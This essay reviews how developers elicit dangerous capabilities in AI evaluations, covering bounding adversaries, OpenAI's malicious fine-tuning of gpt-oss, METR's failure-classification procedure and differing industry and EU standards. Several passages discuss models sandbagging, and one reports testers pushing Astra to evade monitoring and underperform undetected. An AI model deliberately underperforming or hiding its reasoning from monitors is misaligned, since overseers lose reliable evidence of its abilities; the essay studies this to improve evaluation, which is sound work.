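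Human-bounding elicitation is meant to set an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to set an upper bound on what the model might do if its real inputs trigger dangerous behaviour that the test inputs did not. Suppose a company gives a model access to its code, email and servers for six months, after a test that lasted an afternoon and used invented files. Nobody at the company means any harm, but the model might act in ways that it never did in the test, either because it had been sandbagging or because the inputs are so different.

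For both purposes, the developer replaces the untrusted person or model with what Redwood Research calls a "bounding adversary", which has to be at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces. One evaluation described in the essay addressed the concern that a model might slip backdoors into a company's software. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, prompted models to plant backdoors in programming tasks while monitoring was in place. The researchers then used the results to estimate how many backdoors a model might insert in real use.

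For a human adversary, the developer has to compare the red team's labour and skill with the adversary's. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors are probably both more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, so the substitution is reasonable.

Hiring more contractors does much less to bound the model's own behaviour. A model might sandbag only on the few tasks that matter most. It might still be averse to harmful tasks after helpful-only training, or it might imitate how a person would solve a problem when it could do better with its own method. A red team with a state's resources could miss all of these and still be a good stand-in for the state if the state's hackers would miss them too.

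Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as an attempt to find an upper limit on the model's score in a particular deployment. The limit is valid only if the substitution holds, which is easiest to defend when the deployment is "stationary", the essay's term for a fixed model in a fixed environment.

### Standing in for researchers who have not started yet

After an open-weight release, people keep inventing better training methods and scaffolds and applying them to the copies they have downloaded. A red team that tested an open-weight model in 2023 had few of the methods that developers now use to train reasoning models, but anyone who kept the weights can apply those methods to the model today. Redwood Research concludes that a developer probably can't produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community".

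The worst case is hard to match partly because many groups may try to improve the model's capabilities. Suppose any one competent group has a 1% chance of finding, within a year, a method that lifts the model over a capability threshold. A single red team would then have a 99% chance of missing it. If 500 groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and that group can publish its altered model. Real groups read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent and the true figure would be lower, though still far above 1%.

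Redwood Research suggests forecasting how methods will improve and repeating the tests as they do. Repeating the tests works quite well against lone attackers. When the wider community publishes a better way to fine-tune or scaffold a model, the red team can read about it as soon as the attackers can, so it keeps its advantage over them. But the developer has to be able to act on the results. If the model is on the developer's own secure servers, the developer can tighten access the same day it sees a worrying new score.

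Once a model's weights are published, the new score comes too late to prevent anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that no one can withdraw every copy of such a model or ensure that every copy gets a safety update. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to forecast, before release, what other people will manage to do with them for years afterwards. A developer that keeps its model closed can limit its claim to the next few months and renew it when it repeats the tests.

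### OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss

The best-documented attempt at such a forecast dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often estimated possible harm by how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that a determined attacker would modify the model. They retrained a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as such an attacker would, and called this malicious fine-tuning.

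Wallace and colleagues described an adversary with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget, for instance seven figures in US dollars. They assumed it can't train a model of this quality from scratch, which is sensible because anyone who could would gain little from the release. The test went beyond this adversary in one respect, because they used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. They did not say how long the adversary would have.

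Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but they judged the model to be far from the High level there and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that. They trained one version of the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They trained further versions to do as well as possible on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking tasks with a command line.

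For comparison, they used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas. In biology, they used a helpful-only o3 to approximate what people could get from the ordinary o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
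|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

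The training raised many of the biology scores substantially, though partly by ending refusals. The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Finding errors in protocols was harder. Even with extra training data that Wallace and colleagues made for that skill, the model scored below 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not help either.

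The cyber training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model improved slightly on those, but the gain could have been chance, and it stayed below o3. They also ran five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges.

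The gain was small partly for reasons specific to cyber. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser helped little, because the fine-tuned model didn't try to use it in 74% of runs and found something useful in only 4%. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on a stronger model's successful runs and having the model choose among several possible next steps. They report that neither method added more than four percentage points.

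Repeated attempts could add more, at a price. To estimate how many it would take, Wallace and colleagues fitted a variant of the formula for pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. When α is 1, this is the earlier formula for independent attempts. If α were one half, 100 attempts would give the same chance of success as only ten independent ones. They estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

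Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the attacker. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers can run them all, and if each takes an hour, 367 machines can finish them in an hour. An intruder on a hospital's live network would probably set off an alarm long before the last attempt. Wallace and colleagues make much the same distinction, and they call the estimate of 367 naive, since it extends a fitted curve to a distant target.

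Overall, they judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, but would not significantly advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### How bad a case it was

Wallace and colleagues say they may not have elicited the most that gpt-oss could do. Their training sets were small and had gaps. For example, the cyber set covered cryptography well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, although earlier research had found that models do better when a scaffold tracks progress and assigns subtasks to subagents. They also did no additional pre-training, such as on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

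The most striking result, the 0% on the cyber ranges, is less convincing because the scaffolds were basic. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the model's failures in the cyber tests came from general weaknesses as an agent rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. It misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, had trouble using its tools and gave up on promising approaches. A better scaffold might fix some of this. The score also doesn't measure how close the model came, since a model that always failed at the last step would score the same as one that never got started.

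They had some evidence on the missing pre-training. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of certain biology-related data in gpt-oss's pre-training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. They inferred that an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding such data back. The inference is reasonable but limited, because halving the supply of ordinary biology texts differs from removing the hazardous ones. If the filter removed a fact altogether, restoring the document that contained it could give the model an ability it lacked.

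Wallace and colleagues also did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they compared a gpt-oss trained for harm with models more or less as released. The other models' true worst case was probably higher than their scores suggest. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little. It does not show that gpt-oss was safe in itself, and every shortcoming in the training, the data and the scaffolds would lead the evaluation to underestimate how dangerous gpt-oss could be.

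The margin in biology was not large. METR (2025), the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, reviewed the method before the release and described o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold. In an earlier set of four biology tests, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored slightly below o3 on most tests and matched it on others, so a modest improvement in elicitation could have mattered.

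METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, but OpenAI did not publish any. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but would not say what they were or how it had set them. Outsiders could therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the threshold for High. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication.

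The review also shows how much the stated adversary left out. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can keep working on them for years. METR describes a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which others can build on. OpenAI's threat model did not cover this case, which could arise without anyone intending harm. Wallace and colleagues give a budget for their imagined attacker but do not report what their own training runs cost, so readers can't tell whether the test matched a seven-figure effort.

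The study is best read as an estimate of what one capable, well-funded team could get gpt-oss to do in the summer of 2025, mostly through reinforcement learning. That is much more informative than a refusal rate, but "worst case" in the title is too strong because the release made the model permanently available to everyone.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Much of the argument for releasing gpt-oss rested on what other models could already do. This is an argument about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* defines as the extent to which a release would raise or lower a given risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. Absolute risk is the total risk from the model, regardless of the alternatives. If five equally dangerous models are already free to download, a sixth may add almost no marginal risk, even though the absolute risk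 from each model is as high as before.

A developer deciding about one release can fairly ask the marginal question, because holding back a model does little good if people can download an equally capable one elsewhere. A release can also reduce risk by helping defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed ones misclassified the work as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar case for open weights in a July 2026 letter.

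This reasoning becomes a problem when many developers use it in turn. Suppose a score of 50 on some test marks a dangerous level of ability, the best open-weight model scores 30, and developers treat an increase of 4 points as negligible. If five developers in turn each release an open-weight model that scores 4 points higher than the last, the best one will score 50, though each developer truthfully reported a negligible increase over the previous model. Wallace and colleagues warn of this sequence and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

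Noise in the tests makes such steps harder to see. Some of the confidence intervals in the gpt-oss study were several points wide, so a real gain of 4 points could easily look like no difference. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with the best one available on a fixed earlier date, or by checking whether its model has crossed a fixed threshold, because neither reference point changes when somebody else releases a model.

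Using a closed model as the baseline can understate what releasing an open-weight model adds, even when the two get the same score. The closed model's developer can still monitor users and ban some of them, as Anthropic did in 2026 with accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Publishing a model's weights removes that control. The helpful-only o3 in the gpt-oss study has this weakness as a baseline. It shows roughly what a very successful jailbreaker might get from o3, but a real jailbreaker risks losing the account.

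### After gpt-oss

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, GPT-5 scored 27% that month and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High but below Critical, Help Net Security reports. In September, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November with the same rating. OpenAI said this model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

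All of these are closed models, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers from its vetted programme. But in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability by only four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the lag was closer to seven months.

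The Institute did not tune the open-weight models for these tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also considers the network result weaker evidence, because the Institute had fewer scenarios and could not distinguish a lack of hacking skill from an inability to keep a long plan going. If the same lag applied to Astra, an open-weight model with similar cyber ability would appear between about January and April 2027, though this is a crude projection from a short trend. It suggests that a developer who compares a new model only with current open-weight models is using a baseline that will rise quickly.

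The worst case for gpt-oss itself also changes over time. An attacker today might train it on the output of a 2026 model, which was not possible in 2025. OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts to distill its models in this way. Attackers don't need to use gpt-oss, since better open-weight models are now available as a starting point. But the August 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues can't be evidence about methods and materials developed since.

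Developers assessed some open-weight models released in 2026 in a similar way. Thinking Machines tested its Inkling and Inkling-Small models with its own evaluations and sent them to four outside organisations. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Its work bears on Redwood Research's second purpose, bounding what the model itself might do. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities", and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

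As Thinking Machines describes it, that study trained the models to comply with harmful requests and then tested them for dangerous abilities. This corresponds to OpenAI's anti-refusal training. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss for biology and hacking, but the post on Inkling mentions no equivalent. An attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined would probably do more than remove refusals. The conclusion also covers only marginal risk, although Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

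Z.AI took another route with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the model's potential for misuse, it first gave access to vetted security partners, who evaluated the model in controlled settings. It then broadened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer some evidence about real use while it can still decide not to publish the weights. It also gives defenders time to prepare, but once the weights are out, the worst case is the same as for any other open-weight model.

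The framework by Tse and colleagues uses GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, though this calls for a little caution because Z.AI co-wrote the framework. It mainly recommends that a given ability count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one. A closed model's developer can reduce part of the risk through monitoring and restricted access, but neither is available once the weights are public. The evaluator should therefore measure what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, rather than how the model behaves as released.

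Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be. They leave it to a judgement about four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society can absorb. The last can change quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 and cites reports that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. On this reasoning, a model that was acceptable to release in September might not have been in October, even if the model hadn't changed.

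The assessment sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can release the model's weights in full, but only if the remaining risk is acceptable for maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as for the original. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release. If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, so others have to respond to the risk.

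Tse and colleagues ask developers for both a worst-case analysis, which includes simulated attacks on the weights, and a marginal one. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and advise developers to review the threshold periodically. But they match the intensity of testing to a model's position relative to the closed frontier, so that models well below it need only "lighter-touch measures such as simplified evaluation". This was reasonable when the best closed models were themselves below High. With the frontier at Critical in cybersecurity, a model could be well behind it and still able to do serious harm, and a simplified evaluation might miss this.

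## How capabilities are elicited and how much effort is expected

An evaluator who has decided which actor to match still has to choose elicitation methods and decide when to stop. The methods differ in cost and in the access they need. They remove different causes of failure, so the evaluator can usually choose what to try next based on why the model failed.

### The main methods, roughly in order of cost

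Prompting takes the least effort of any method and needs only a chat window. Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding, and a few worked examples show the model what kind of answer the grader accepts. A prompt can also supply a missing fact, such as today's date, or correct a model that wrongly treats the internet as unavailable. But a prompt can't give a model a tool it lacks, and a prompt that helps one model may not help another. The AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

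Tools and scaffolds usually require API access. With a command line, a model can run its exploit, read the error message and try again. With a file for notes, it can keep working on a task that exceeds its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Evaluators can also have several copies of a model criticise one another's work. These additions help a model that had no way to act, calculate or remember, but they help much less if it has misunderstood how its target works. A badly built scaffold also causes failures, like the truncated scan output in the hospital example. The Frontier Model Forum points out that evaluators typically test one model at a time, while an attacker might use one model for ideas and another to work out the details.

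More computation can mean a larger token budget, longer runs or more attempts. It helps if the model ran out of budget or failed by chance, but not if it makes the same mistake every time. In a protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR suggests a budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If a security engineer would need eight hours at $100 an hour, the model should get at least $1,600 of computation.

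Repeated runs also make the score more reliable. METR found that results could vary a lot between runs, even with identical prompts and the usual randomness in word choice turned off. If a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, but the confidence interval includes the threshold, METR advises rerunning all the tasks until the interval lies below it, or else treating the model as above it. The confidence interval has to be adjusted for this repeated checking, because a developer who stops as soon as the interval falls below the threshold will sometimes stop on a lucky result.

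A helpful-only version of a model removes refusals, including those where the model gives a vague answer instead of openly declining. Outsiders can get one only from the developer, unless the weights are public and they can train their own. Removing refusals doesn't fix other causes of failure, so a model that doesn't understand a laboratory protocol will still explain it wrongly.

Fine-tuning on similar tasks is the most demanding method for an evaluator, who needs the weights or a hosted fine-tuning service, as well as training examples, computing power and skilled staff. It can fix failures that prompts only partly correct, such as giving up early or describing a task instead of doing it. It can also bring out latent skills that no prompt has brought out. It won't give the model a new ability if there are too few training examples to teach it. The retraining of gpt-oss is the most complete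 public example.

This order is only approximate. Running dozens of agents for more than a day, as OpenAI did with Astra, may well cost more than a small fine-tuning run. Evaluators also combine the methods, for example by fine-tuning a model to use its tools better.

### METR's procedure

In 2024 METR published elicitation guidelines, probably the first detailed public procedure of this kind. METR designed them mainly for tests of autonomous abilities, though in principle they apply to any capability. The resulting score is meant to reflect what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". The evaluator does only some of this enhancement, then reads the remaining failures and judges which ones more work would probably fix.

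The evaluator needs two sets of tasks. On the development set they can experiment freely, and they keep the test set for the final score. They start with the best scaffold available and basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. Then they run the model on the development set, find the most important causes of failure, fix what they can and run it again. METR sorts the failures into three kinds:

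- **Spurious** failures have little to do with ability, and the same small repair would work on nearly any task. Examples are refusals, crashes and a bug that cuts off the instructions.
- **Real** failures have no obvious repair. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult concept, or fail to use information from earlier in a long task.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy repair for the task at hand, but the repair might do harm elsewhere. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help here and cause careless mistakes on other tasks.

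When a failure comes from the model's behaviour rather than a bug, METR checks whether the mistakes all go in one direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, the failure is probably spurious, and an instruction or a little training should correct it. If it underestimates the difficulty of some tasks and overestimates that of others, it is bad at judging difficulty, which counts as a real failure. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should also be able to spot and correct a spurious failure.

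The evaluator can move on once they have fixed every spurious failure on the development set and dealt with all the other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can instead move on after dealing with the five biggest causes.

On the test set, the evaluator still repairs spurious failures. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures alone. They can either repair tradeoffs like spurious failures, or try to fix them on the development set and accept whatever failures remain on the test set.

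Treating the two cases differently makes sense because restoring a cut-off instruction doesn't reveal how to solve the task, whereas explaining a concept the model has misunderstood would give away part of the answer.

### Twenty failed runs

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of 30 test tasks. The model succeeds on 10 and fails on 20, and the transcripts show the following.

| Kind of failure | Runs | What happened |
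|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 8 | The model refused (3) or submitted unchecked work with plenty of budget left (2), the scaffold cut off the instructions (2), the run crashed (1) |
| Tradeoff | 5 | The model ran out of tokens through excessive checking (3), the browsing tool misread an unusual website (2) |
| Real | 7 | The model misunderstood a technical concept (4) or lost track of earlier information (3) |

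The evaluator repairs the eight spurious failures and reruns those tasks. Five now succeed, and three fail again for real reasons. The evaluator may leave the five tradeoff failures as failures, because they already tried to fix the tradeoffs on the development set. Suppose three of these five would succeed if the evaluator repaired and reran them too.

| How the evaluator treats the failures | Successes out of 30 | Score |
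|---|---|---|
| Repairs nothing | 10 | 33% |
| Reruns spurious failures, leaves tradeoffs | 15 | 50% |
| Reruns spurious failures and tradeoffs | 18 | 60% |
| Counts spurious failures and tradeoffs as successes | 23 | 77% |

METR's guidelines permit any of the last three. If the capability threshold were 55%, the choice would determine whether the model crossed it, so the evaluator should choose before seeing the results and state the choice in the report. Counting failures as successes avoids reruns and is cautious, but in this example it credits the model with five tasks that it would still have failed.

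The seven real failures count against the model in every row. METR's definition of "real" includes failures that a more sophisticated scaffold might fix, if building it would take a lot of work. An attacker with a year to spare could build one. The label therefore means that the evaluator knew of no easy fix at the time, and it can become outdated as scaffolds improve.

METR based the guidelines on its own experience of which failures were easy to fix, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds are natural groups that behave as expected. A direct test would be to give a second team a month to work on failures that the first team had labelled real, and count how many it fixed. If the second team fixed most of them, a score of 50% in the example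 would be far too low.

### Red flags, review and attestation

METR lists several signs that an evaluation has gone wrong. A model should succeed on nearly all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest, with a fairly smooth decline in between. If it often fails easy tasks, the elicitation was probably poor. If it solves a few very hard ones, a lucky guess may be enough to pass them. Large swings in score on the same task are also suspicious. A model that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six runs may be crashing on some of them, or the instructions may be ambiguous.

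METR also considers it evidence of gaming if the total score falls significantly after the evaluator excludes or reruns some runs, because evaluators should not use their discretion over spurious failures to lower the score. It advises trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the result is reasonable.

An outside reviewer can check much of this from the transcripts of the test runs. Each failed run should come with a summary of why the model failed, and the evaluator needs an accepted reason for leaving the failure unfixed. For example, the evaluator may have tried to fix it on the development set without success, or found a fix that worked there but not on the test set. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous in cyber operations, also calls for independent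 review of the transcripts. It accepts evidence of fine-tuning as a sign of adequate elicitation but notes that such indirect evidence has limits.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR accepts that another team might still try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week. Ideally, someone tests the declaration afterwards by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the model's later performance with the evaluators' projections.

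All of this depends on transcripts that show why the model failed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that when its testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. A reviewer reading such a transcript might well classify the failure as real and leave it in the score. The testers were trying to produce this behaviour, so the finding isn't evidence that Astra sandbagged in its capability evaluations. But a convincing explanation in a transcript is weaker evidence of why the model failed than it would be if the model couldn't hide its reasons.

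### How much effort is enough

Since METR published its guidelines, developers and regulators have set their own standards, and the key wording differs more than one might expect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives Google DeepMind's view. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that sign up to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to its own models.

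| Source | Standard | What the evaluator must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Effort "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out" | How hard the attacker would try |
| Frontier Model Forum | "what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve given their resources and available alternatives" | The attacker's resources and other options |
| EU Code | "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" that also matches misuse actors | The best current methods and the attacker's abilities |
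| OpenAI | "the full extent of model capabilities" | What the model could do at its best |
| METR | No known way for another team to "rapidly and predictably improve" the score | What improvements are already known to work |

The Frontier Model Forum mentions alternatives to the model because an attacker won't spend a month coaxing it to give information that is in a textbook. This can justify less elicitation effort for some tasks. It also ties the standard for effort to marginal risk, which is a problem because the alternatives get better each year.

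Matching the attacker's resources is a sensible aim, but outsiders can't check it unless the developer says what resources it assumes the attacker has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded company policies, including one that promised the resources applied to elicitation would be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the company's threat models. The policy listed fine-tuning and multi-agent set-ups among its methods. The assessors gave it 75% on this point and wanted to know what resources the company assumed those actors to have, and how much computation it spent on fine-tuning.

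In its paper, Google DeepMind argues that evaluators can always find another way to improve a model's performance, so there is no natural place to stop. It considers having evaluators put in more effort than an attacker would, adjusted for quality, but judges this "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort". It says the appropriate amount of effort "remains an open question".

Only matching an attacker's effort conflicts with Redwood Research's requirement that the people standing in for the attacker be at least as dangerous as the attacker. If both sides are equally skilled and put in equal effort, luck decides which finds the better method, and the attacker will do better about half the time. Comparable effort can therefore give a fair estimate of what a typical attacker would achieve, but evaluators have to do more to set an upper limit on what any attacker would achieve.

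The EU Code avoids part of this problem by requiring evaluators both to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what an attacker could do. The second requirement adds little for novices, who fall well short of the state of the art. For a state with stolen weights and its own specialist data, it may demand more than the best published methods. The Code also requires evaluators to match the model's expected use, including the tools and scaffolds customers will have, and to minimise the risk that the model deceives them during the test, for instance by sandbagging.

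No evaluation could measure the full extent of a model's capabilities. OpenAI's framework describes its elicitation more modestly, as "designed to detect the threshold levels of capability" that it has identified as dangerous. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, the framework also treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. It provides for frequent automated evaluations and occasional deeper ones, but according to the post, the framework gives no details of the capability evaluations themselves. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI says it will either use elicitation that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging.

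These commitments also differ in legal force. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU Code is voluntary and was meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies may show compliance in other ways. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting that framework, so its wording on elicitation may change.

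### What developers report

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared what eight developers had disclosed with what the EU Code requires. It found elicitation methods reported for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none mentioned for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

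Anthropic reported the widest range of elicitation methods. Its evaluators gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 flexible token limits in cyber tests, scaffolds that automatically summarised earlier work, and tools in both cyber and biology. For tests on biological, chemical and similar weapons, they rewrote prompts after analysing failures and used helpful-only versions of the model. OpenAI reported using tools and repeated attempts for GPT-5. It also applied helpful-only training, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant", but didn't specify in its system card which evaluations used each method. Google DeepMind reported using scaffolds, tools, prompting and many repeated attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the comparison lists no helpful-only version.

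The developers also used different numbers of attempts. Anthropic reported pass@5 on a virology test, OpenAI pass@12 on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind between 10 and 50 attempts in cyber tests. A model that solves a task on 5% of independent attempts would pass 23% of the time with 5 attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50. Readers therefore can't compare different companies' headline scores without adjusting for the number of attempts. Developers can also divide the same total running time differently. In its tests of machine-learning research, Google DeepMind split about 32 hours into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Many short runs suit tasks where a fresh start helps but are less suited than a few long ones to tasks that need sustained work.

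The comparison lists no fine-tuning on tasks similar to the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-5, it lists custom post-training, such as helpful-only versions. The EU Code includes fine-tuning among the expected elicitation methods, and fine-tuning matters most when weights are stolen. On this evidence, developers widely used the less demanding methods but did not show that their elicitation matched that of an attacker who could train the model.

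Some tests that developers reported in 2026 were more ambitious. OpenAI reported an expert-led browser attack with Astra, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave results for helpful-only versions of their models.

### Time and access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can do only as much elicitation as the access granted by the developer allows. The EU Code is the most specific about what that access should include. Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, and, where appropriate, its written reasoning and internal activations. They also need enough computation to run long tests, run tests in parallel and repeat them. Like METR's procedure, the Code calls for engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the score.

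The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests for most risks and methods. METR similarly wanted a small team to be able to complete its protocol for autonomous abilities in about a month, on a budget of a few million dollars. Industry practice has been faster. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that testing a model for a specific dangerous skill could take from a few days to a couple of weeks, even when the model was near a threshold. That period starts when the evaluators receive the model, and they may have designed their tests beforehand, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, a few days leaves little time to read transcripts, repair a scaffold and rerun the tests.

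Developers who follow the Code must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or an early search finds nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code also forbids developers from storing or analysing the outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them and make the test useless.

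Several model releases in 2026 included outside testing, among them Astra and Thinking Machines' Inkling models. When such a test finds no dangerous ability, the reader needs to know how many days the evaluator had, which version of the model they tested and whether they could fine-tune it. A week with the public version is a very different test from a month with a helpful-only version, even if both produce the same score.

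### Whether strong elicitation overstates ability

An evaluator who spends weeks tuning a model may get more out of it than any attacker would, or may tune it so closely to the test that the score means little. Overfitting can inflate or lower a score. If an evaluator fits a scaffold too closely to the development tasks, the score on those tasks rises, but the score on the test set may fall and understate the model's ability. METR advises comparing the two scores and, if the development score is much higher, trying a less closely fitted version on the test set to see whether the tuning lowered the test score.

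Memorisation inflates scores. METR advises evaluators to exclude a task if they find specific evidence that the model has seen the solution. For example, the model might quote an existing solution word for word, or write a finished program straight out when the task normally takes several rounds of debugging. An unusually high score alone is not enough, because a developer could use that rule to discard its model's most worrying successes.

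METR applies the same caution to faulty tasks that accept wrong answers. Evaluators should change and rerun such a task only if the code clearly departs from the task's specification, or if new human testers find it significantly easier than the original ones did. These rules are stricter than those for excusing failures, because a developer that wants a low score gains from declaring successes invalid. This asymmetry biases scores slightly upward. For example, if an evaluator mistakes four real failures for spurious ones, and the model succeeds on such tasks half the time, rerunning them will add about two successes.

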